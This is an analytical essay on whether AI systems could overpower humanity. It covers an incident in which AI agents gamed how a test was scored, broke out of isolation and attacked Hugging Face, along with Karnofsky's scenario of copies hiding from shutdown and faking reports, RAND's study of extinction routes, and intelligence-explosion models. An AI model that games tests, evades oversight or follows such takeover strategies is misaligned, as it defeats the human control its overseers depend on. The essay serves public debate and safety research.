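Kaplan is right about the test and that words like "conspirators" can mislead. But running one program 1,200 times does not make the result any weaker, because copies that share information and divide the work can do more than one copy alone. Bales and colleagues count large numbers of capable copies as one route to catastrophe. Kaplan's comparison with a car without brakes also leaves out what surprised the investigators, which was that a copy recruited several hundred others to find out how the test was scored.

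METR and researchers in AI alignment, who try to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, stress that nobody asked for this behaviour. OpenAI has moved towards their view. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the attack as a security problem, and now attributes it to models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Training by reward is a plausible cause. If a program checks only the final answer, cheating that reaches it earns the same reward as honest work, so training makes both more likely.

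Both sides can be right, because poor isolation explains how the agents got out and training may explain why they tried. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have tended to cheat. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. A single careless test is therefore a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

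There is more disagreement about how close the incident came to a takeover. Cotra wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the year's incidents at Level 2 on a five-level scale of loss of control that starts at 0. In the Institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. The scale classifies signs that people are losing control, so incidents that do little harm can still score fairly high.

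Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in lectures in November 2026 that the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would (summarised in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

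Both of those missing elements are aims. If nothing else were missing, sceptics who think such a system is impossible would already have been proved wrong. But the agents' task was easier than a takeover. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and most of the time nobody was trying to stop them. Organising a large attack under those conditions is impressive, but it provides little evidence about how the agents would fare if people fought back.

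### How Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds

The incidents tested Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people would stay in control of advanced AI. In a September 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they tried to combine the views of security practitioners and alignment researchers. In the third part, they listed what they had got wrong.

They admit three mistakes. They focused their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on risks from widely used systems and wrote too little about what might go wrong while companies were still developing and testing a model. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they understated how uneven AI abilities are, which led them to underestimate how fast models could improve in a single field such as hacking.

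The second mistake damages their argument most, because they had relied on commercial incentives to make companies careful. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid a public scandal, yet it did not use known methods that, in their view, would have prevented the attack. They now want to make companies liable for what their agents do and to set standards for how companies govern themselves, which amounts to conceding that the market alone has not been enough.

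The third mistake matters more for whether a threatening system is possible. A forecast based on the average pace of progress can be badly wrong about the one ability an attack needs. The same could happen in biology or persuasion, but the authors single out hacking because agents can do it without human help or physical equipment. They think it's plausible that AI will give attackers an advantage over defenders, and they suggest the Morris worm as a comparison for what may come.

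They also defend much of their earlier position, including the "continuity hypothesis" that dangers would appear gradually. They think the incidents support it, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while it was still far from causing serious harm and while the agents were bad at hiding their tracks. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. They say it remains to be seen whether companies will change in response.

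This is fair, but a gradual increase in danger helps people only if they notice it and act faster than it grows, and the warnings so far have come late. According to The Indian Express, the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack went on for two months before anyone realised. Techdirt reports that OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki case for many months before announcing it. Even agents that are bad at hiding will give little warning if nobody is looking, and better agents may leave less evidence.

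Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that any agent outside human control is catastrophic in itself. They prefer to identify particular dangers, such as cyber attacks, and build defences against each. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, but they now say that this requires investment and remains an unsolved problem. They and the alignment researchers are closer than they seem on whether a threatening system can be built, because if controls need constant improvement, systems might become dangerous without it.

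### Abilities that no system has shown

By the end of 2026, nobody had published evidence of an AI system that kept itself running for long while people who knew about it tried to remove it. Much simpler programs have done something like this. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later because their owners never cleaned them. But a worm can run on almost any computer, while a leading AI model needs powerful chips, which are mostly in data centres whose owners watch their electricity bills and can cut the power.

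No system has beaten a capable defender who knew about the attack and kept responding to it. The agents in AISI's network faced no defenders, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about three days. No system has kept a harmful project secret from people who were looking for it, or supported itself for months with its own money and computers.

Physical capabilities have been tested even less. No AI system is known to have made a biological weapon, and none has kept its own hardware supplied and powered without human workers in mines, factories and power stations. Because current systems depend on these workers, one that defeated humanity too early might soon stop running.

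Some of these gaps may exist because no system has tried. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a good score, and surviving after the test would not have improved it. Researchers also can't responsibly release a system to see whether people could remove it. Some of the evidence is also out of date, because the randomised trial in biology and the self-replication studies tested models from 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had released successors even to the models that caused alarm that summer.

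## Would superior intelligence be enough to overpower humanity?

Many sceptics accept that machines may one day outthink people at almost everything, but doubt that this would let them overpower humanity. Intelligence alone does not move soldiers, build factories or make anyone obey. The most intelligent people rarely run countries, and those who do run them depend on the cooperation of millions of others.

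### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think talk of intelligence distracts from power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have knowledge and technology. Compared with people without them, modern people are in a sense already "superintelligent".

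Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a future AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, not with a person working alone. If a model can find flaws in software faster than any hacker, the software's owners can use a similar model to find and fix them first. Defenders can also examine the internal workings of an AI system they suspect, which they can't do with a human opponent.

Chess is an exception, as they admit, because a human partner adds almost nothing to a modern chess program. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. They think people in many other fields already do about as well as possible, because the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting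 events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Neither prediction has failed so far. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model on its ForecastBench test, with an average error score of 0.081 against 0.101. (A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.) The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026, but a tie would not refute the prediction about forecasting. The donation experiments don't test the prediction about persuasion, because the requests were so small.

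Stone Age people had the same brains as we do, so a difference in brains cannot explain why we are more powerful than they were. But some mental abilities still seem necessary for accumulating technology, since chimpanzees have had just as long to invent it and haven't built up anything like ours. An AI system that had these abilities could invent and use tools too.

The comparison with people who have AI tools is reassuring only if those tools help the people using them. Defenders might rely on copies of the system attacking them, or on one trained in much the same way. This is plausible, since METR's investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read the messages of agents that included GPT-5.6 Sol. Another limitation is that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, even though a struggle for control of the world might well involve armies.

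### What thinking cannot replace

A very intelligent system would still have to learn some things by trying them out. Yudkowsky thought it would need very little evidence, claiming in 2008 that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Even if so, it could not tell whether the hypothesis was correct, because Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Astronomers had to photograph a solar eclipse in 1919 to get good evidence for Einstein's theory.

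Faster thinking also does little to shorten the time a project spends waiting for experiments, which limits the total gain just as human review does under Amdahl's law. A system could replace some experiments with calculation, as AlphaFold did when it predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades.

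Practical skill is another obstacle, because people often can't put what they know into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded using only published descriptions, and that every successful team had been in contact with someone who had already built one. This may partly explain why access to language models made no clear difference to beginners in the biology trial. A hostile system could hire people who already had the skill, but it would then depend on them.

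Some things, such as the weather, are also impossible to predict far ahead, however clever the forecaster, because small errors grow exponentially. If an error takes a time d to double, a forecast remains useful for a time

T = d × log₂(E/e)

where e is the error in the first measurement and E is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Suppose errors double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is about 2¹⁰. Politics and war may be no easier to predict, so a long plan for defeating humanity would probably go wrong somewhere. The same limit applies to the people opposing it, however, and a good general wins by adapting faster than the enemy, not by foreseeing the whole war.

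Finally, a computer needs electricity, replacement chips and repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these with little human help, but somebody still has to replace burned-out chips. Robots could eventually do that job. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI. But the robots would also need factories, supplied by mines.

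These obstacles would slow a hostile system down and force it to rely on people for a long time. They would be most serious for a system that had to win quickly and in secret. A system that could wait while people built robots and automated power stations for their own reasons would face fewer obstacles every year.

### Has anyone described how it would happen?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists accepted such claims because they came from people who make the technology. The complaint is fair, since knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on epidemics or war, but the claims could still be right.

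Marcus replied to Coxon within days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day. But he says that even if they wanted to take over the world and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how this would kill every human. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation, and he thinks that people who predict doom know nothing about how wars work.

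The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He reviewed it for the Times Literary Supplement, where he took its details more seriously than the New York Times had but found several flaws in its argument. He still finds its account of how humanity would die unconvincing. In his note announcing the review, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book.

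Marcus thinks AI is dangerous. In October he warned that it will cause deaths and that companies cannot be left to police themselves, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026). But he doubts the step in the argument from a machine that is smarter than people to the annihilation of everyone. That doubt applies much less to the claim that a machine could permanently take control, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

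### RAND's attempt to find a way

A team at RAND had already tried to fill in the step that Marcus says is missing. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed using three existing dangers. They did not count a disaster that left a few thousand people alive, because even a population that small could eventually revive the species.

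| Route | Could it kill everyone? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with every warhead in the world | People are too numerous and too spread out, and some farmland would escape the fallout |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too |
| Changing the climate | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger greenhouse gases | The AI would have to produce them on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it |

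These results depend heavily on the standard of complete extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would leave more than 800,000 survivors.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
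- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) says the report found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

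The RAND study gives sceptics good reasons to think that extinction would be very hard to bring about, especially by nuclear war. It does not show that extinction is impossible, since the team could not rule out two of the three routes. The study also raises a problem for Kaplan's view, which he gave to Mounk, that AI is a "made-up risk" while biological warfare and possibly nuclear war are real ones. RAND treated both as means an AI might use, so anyone who takes biological warfare seriously needs a reason to think that an AI could not wage it.

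Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not need to kill everyone at once. After taking control, it could deal with the survivors over as long a period as it liked, and past genocides show that a government can kill much of a population with simple weapons. This is a good answer to the arithmetic about survivors, but it assumes that the AI has already won control, the step that Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor find hardest to believe.

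### Karnofsky's army of copies

Karnofsky argues that an AI would not need extraordinary intelligence to win control. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He then uses estimates from a report by Cotra to calculate how many copies of it could exist.

He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computers that trained the system could therefore run it for

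10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years. If the training took a year, the same computers could spend the next year running about 300 million copies. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and their number could grow into the billions.

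The number of copies depends on how much computation it takes to train the system compared with running it. If a human-level system took only 10²⁷ calculations to train, about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the same computers could run only about 300,000 copies. The copies might also be more expensive to run than Karnofsky assumes. Late in 2024, an early version of o3 used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a single difficult puzzle, and nobody could afford millions of workers at that price. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. High running costs might therefore delay Karnofsky's AI workforce by only a few years.

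*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that they would be much use outside certain industries. As copies, they would also share the same blind spots. But the critique accepts that a takeover is plausible and says Karnofsky's conclusion does not depend on such large numbers.

Karnofsky compares the AI copies to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison omits that the copies would be running in our data centres, where people could switch them off. He replies that they could find somewhere safe from shutdown, perhaps by recruiting people to rent servers for them or by faking their reports so that a company believed they were working for it. He suggests that a huge population of AIs could even hide underground.

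The AI copies could probably be numerous or hidden, but not both. One of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, enough for ten copies on Karnofsky's figures, and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Running 300 million copies would therefore take 30 million chips and over 40 gigawatts, more than forty times the power of the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. Better chips would reduce this, but hardly enough to hide them. A group of 10,000 copies would need only about 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts, which would be much easier to disguise as an ordinary business. That many skilled workers could do a lot of damage, but humans would still far outnumber them.

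Some people expect the AIs of different companies and governments to keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that having many AIs would not protect us if they sided with each other against us. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but all came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival systems would cooperate.

He expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it will be profitable. In the main version of his scenario, the copies therefore do not have to hide or seize anything at first. Companies would run them in their own data centres, put them in charge of vehicles and factories, and perhaps let them operate military drones. The copies would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of winning.

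### Can a claim about unforeseeable moves be tested?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much more one-sided contest. *Book Review* summarizes their thesis as saying that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques, everyone will die. The reviewer agrees but would add "probably". *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, argues that machines would not stop at human level. The width of the birth canal limited human brain size, while a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips.

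One reader commenting on *The Problem* points out that AI systems about as good as people might exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. The superhuman systems would then arrive in a very different world from ours. For example, people might have used the earlier systems to strengthen their defences, or might have come to depend on those systems completely.

The book includes a story in which an AI escapes from its developer, releases a disease and makes the survivors depend on its help. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast, because they argue that nobody can predict how a more intelligent opponent will win. An amateur playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can be confident of losing. They conclude that our failure to foresee how an AI could win is no evidence that it couldn't.

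If human experts look for a way that a hostile superintelligence could win and don't find one, that is always some evidence that no such way exists, but it is weak evidence when the experts are much less able than the superintelligence. Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that there is a way. If the experts had only a 10% chance of finding it, their failure should lower that person's confidence to about 47% (0.45/0.95). If they had an 80% chance, it should fall to about 17% (0.1/0.6). The three people at RAND who searched would probably have missed most of what a superintelligence could find.

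But the failure is not evidence that a winning move exists either. We can be confident that the champion will beat the amateur because champions have done so many times. We have no record of superintelligences fighting civilisations, so confidence that a superintelligence would win needs a different basis.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that a small force can win by unfamiliar means. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. The Aztecs had never seen horses or guns and could not have foreseen the smallpox that killed so many of them. But Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and few people would say he won because the Spanish were more intelligent. The conquest therefore also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power comes from technology and circumstances.

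Chess shows that skill can only partly make up for a shortage of resources. The best programs can start a knight down against a grandmaster and still win fast games, but no player, however skilled, can give checkmate with only a king. A superintelligence confined to a single disconnected computer might be close to that position, while one that ran half the world's factories would start well ahead. Because the result depends on more than intelligence, the claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity needs an account of the resources it would have. Karnofsky tries to provide one.

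Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims that no evidence could refute. The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, though this does not make them wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is technically falsifiable, since it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence under present conditions and humanity survived. But if the thesis is true, nobody would survive the experiment to learn from it.

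Researchers could test weaker versions more safely by giving AI systems a poor starting position against prepared human teams in cyber security, business or war games, and seeing how much of a disadvantage better planning can overcome. If systems that planned far better than people kept losing from slightly worse positions, this would count against Yudkowsky and Soares. They could fairly reply that any exercise limits the available moves, and that much of the danger comes from moves nobody has thought to include. But if they rejected every such test in advance, they would deserve the accusation.

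Marcus's position has a similar weakness. He can always ask for a more detailed account of how humanity would die, and the more detail an account contains, the less likely it is to be exactly right. Narayanan and Kapoor run a greater risk of being proved wrong, because they name tasks at which they expect AI not to surpass people.

### Disaster without a decisive strike

In all of these scenarios, machines defeat people. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive kind of existential risk and contrasts it with an accumulative kind, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover. In her main example, manipulation, cyber attacks, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights make each other worse. A shock that a healthy society would have survived, such as a long power cut, then causes a collapse, even if no AI system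 planned it or is especially intelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor take such harms very seriously but doubt that they would be an existential catastrophe. Societies have recovered from world wars and severe epidemics, which supports their view. Karnofsky, who worries far more about AI than they do, also regards civilisation as robust for this reason. Kasirzadeh's account describes well how a collapse might begin, but it also needs to explain why people could never rebuild.

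Jan Kulveit and colleagues try to explain the permanence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats too many of these people may face strikes, lost revenue or an army that refuses to shoot.

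If AI did the work more cheaply, this dependence would disappear. A government that got its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated forces would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Citizens might still vote, but they would have little to bargain with if officials ignored the result. The three systems could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that gained from automation could lobby for laws that favoured more of it, and AI-written media could persuade people to accept those laws. People might eventually be unable to reverse the process, because nothing important would depend on them.

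States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of their rulers have been able to ignore their subjects. Others, such as Norway, have remained democratic, so people who lose economic leverage do not necessarily lose political power. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are in place first. But even oil states still need human soldiers and police, and nobody has seen what happens in a state that needs none.

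### If people hand over power willingly

The distinction between capability and power weakens the case for a sudden takeover, but people sometimes hand power over. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt bought large numbers of enslaved soldiers, the Mamluks, because he thought they would be more loyal than his own commanders. After he died, they killed his heir and ruled the country for more than 250 years. They didn't need to be smarter than everyone else in Egypt, because the sultan had already armed them.

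Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an organisation will not let a system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones, so a system that misbehaves will fail early. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They admit that a system might behave well only until it had enough power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

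AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that they look only at the most cautious organisations, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok publicly praised Hitler. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people continued to rely on it for facts. This shows that people do not always stop using a system after an embarrassing failure. It is weaker evidence about giving an AI control of a power grid, where a failure would harm the owner far more than embarrassment would.

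A good record is also weaker evidence about a system that would act differently once it had the upper hand. The Mamluks served the old sultan loyally, and no test of their service during his lifetime would have revealed what they would do after his death. If people could examine a system's reasoning well enough to detect such a plan, Narayanan and Kapoor's answer would be much stronger. Otherwise, their gradual process might give the most power to the systems best at earning trust.

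If people hand over power, some of the sceptical arguments weaken more than others. AI systems' need for electricity, chips and repair would protect people very little once those systems ran the power stations and the robots that maintained them. Practical skill would also be less of an obstacle, because people would have built machines that had it. Ordinary business decisions would give AI systems the control over physical systems that RAND considers necessary. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans, and that if a handful of companies run millions of copies of a few models, about ten minds might decide almost everything.

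The strongest reason to doubt that superior intelligence would be enough is that change is slow. Replacing the workers in mines, factories, armies and ministries would take years even if the software were ready, and people could change their minds along the way. How much this helps depends on whether people could still switch the systems off and manage without them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Technicians got most of them working again within days, many by hand, because they still knew how the machines worked and nothing was trying to stop them.

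## Could AI research done by AI close the gap?

Many people who worry about AI accept that today's systems could not defeat humanity, but expect AI to build systems that could. If they are right, the limits of current models are a poor guide to what models will be able to do after a few years of research done by AI.

### Good's argument and its critics

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

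By Good's definition, the machine would be a better designer than any person, but it might not be able to design something better than itself, and any improvements might be small or slow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. The improvements might also shrink with each redesign. If the first redesign added half of the original machine's intelligence, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, no machine would be more than twice as intelligent as the original.

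François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that no single human brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself, and that civilisation makes such advances over generations. He added that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace while the resources it uses grow exponentially. His point about single brains is less convincing when applied to millions of AI copies that share their results, since they would be more like a civilisation than a brain.

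The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find, and that slow steps such as experiments and chip manufacturing hold up the rest of the work. His best example is that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the doublings continued for decades because the industry kept hiring. If better AI supplied extra researchers quickly enough, AI progress could continue in the same way, or even speed up.

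### A race between two effects

Economists have an equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In models of AI research, A usually stands for efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ sets the overall speed. The return to research effort, λ, is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

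Thorstad's objection, in mathematical form, is that if L stays the same, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and one doubling takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that takes four.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research. The number of them that a company can run is its computing power multiplied by their efficiency, so L grows in proportion to A. If computing power is fixed, and we choose units that remove the constants, the equation becomes:

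dA/dt = A^(1−β+λ)

Each doubling now takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |

A sceptic and a believer can therefore accept the same equation and reach opposite conclusions, because modest changes in two uncertain numbers turn a predicted slowdown into a predicted explosion. The equation also assumes that many less capable researchers can substitute for a few brilliant ones. Ord (2026) says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the supply of AI workers grows rapidly but they need not become more intelligent. He regards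 it as something of a lower bound, since those workers could also do research on making AI more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

In the last row of the table, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into less than eight years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation would stop describing reality before then, just as an exponential equation stops describing a population's growth when food runs out.

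His August 2026 paper shows that the infinity also depends on the unrealistic assumption that each improvement immediately helps with the next one. Developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this process the generation time.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per six months. If improvements take effect continuously, A becomes infinite after six months. If each new model takes six months to build, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite after any number of years. For A to become infinite, the time taken to build each model would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

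Ord thinks this very unlikely. An AI system might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better initial training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over from human researchers. He thinks it could then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once new generations could not be produced any faster, and finally level off.

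A threatening AI system would need only enough growth to overpower humanity, and growth might level off after that point. Sceptics therefore can't rule out such a system by arguing that nothing can grow forever. But growth could also level off well before that point. The possible ceilings Ord lists include the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, of the available training data and of the AI that starts the process. His mathematics cannot show which ceiling would be reached first. He also warns that nobody can tell from a period of accelerating growth whether it will continue to explode.

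### What if computing power is fixed?

Companies can copy software in seconds, but new data centres take years to build. An intelligence explosion that happened within months would therefore have to run on roughly the chips that already exist. Tadepalli works out what this would require in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

Tadepalli objects to the assumption that quantity can replace quality. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, and AI can do only some of them. AI must therefore both become more efficient and take on new tasks fast enough. If it becomes more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research.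 If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power across more and more work.

He estimates that the share of tasks AI can do has been growing fast enough, mainly because time horizons have been doubling every few months. Efficiency has been growing only barely fast enough. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that figure to be above 2.

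That margin is far too small to rely on. Estimates of efficiency growth in Tadepalli's sources range from about 9% to more than threefold a year. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations he ran across the plausible values. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose, and the figures come from years when computing power was also growing. The result does suggest that nobody can use past trends to confidently rule an explosion in or out.

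His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which may be the tightest limit. A million AI researchers with excellent ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from leading AI companies to estimate whether more thinking can make up for less computing power. They found that it can in one version of their calculation, but not in another that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models.

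Experiments also take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who choose which ideas to test. More intelligent researchers are more likely to pick a promising idea, but their tests take just as long. A researcher who picks well 90% of the time can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10% of the time. This limit follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence, and a real researcher might also invent a quicker test. Luuk accepts that the obstacle is weaker in purely digital fields. In his simulations, even a perfect researcher took nearly 100 times as long with slow tests, like those in the physical sciences, as with fast ones. AI research is mostly digital, but its most important test, training a large new model, can take months.

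### How much research does AI do now?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi, a professor of management in Tunis, claimed that there had been "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. He argued that humans had come up with every major design advance, and that annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 16 points to under 4 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year. The exam results are weak evidence, because the best models were already scoring around 90% and had little left to gain. El Louadi was right that no system was improving itself without people, and this was still true a year later, but AI's share of the work has grown quickly since he wrote.

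Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how automated each was. Anthropic did not publish the list of tasks or their individual ratings. The table shows the index alongside one figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and two that METR collected inside the company and The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

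| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using ratings by its own models |
| Code that contributors add per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as much in spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times as high as without AI | Staff estimates in informal polls and interviews |
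| Speed of progress on benchmarks, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The first three figures measure activity, and the staff's impressions may be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools are much better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

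Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful for code written by AI. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Making researchers faster also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take about a fortyfold gain in productivity, at a time when its staff had reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about a fivefold gain would be enough. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, so we can infer very little about the speed of progress from productivity figures.

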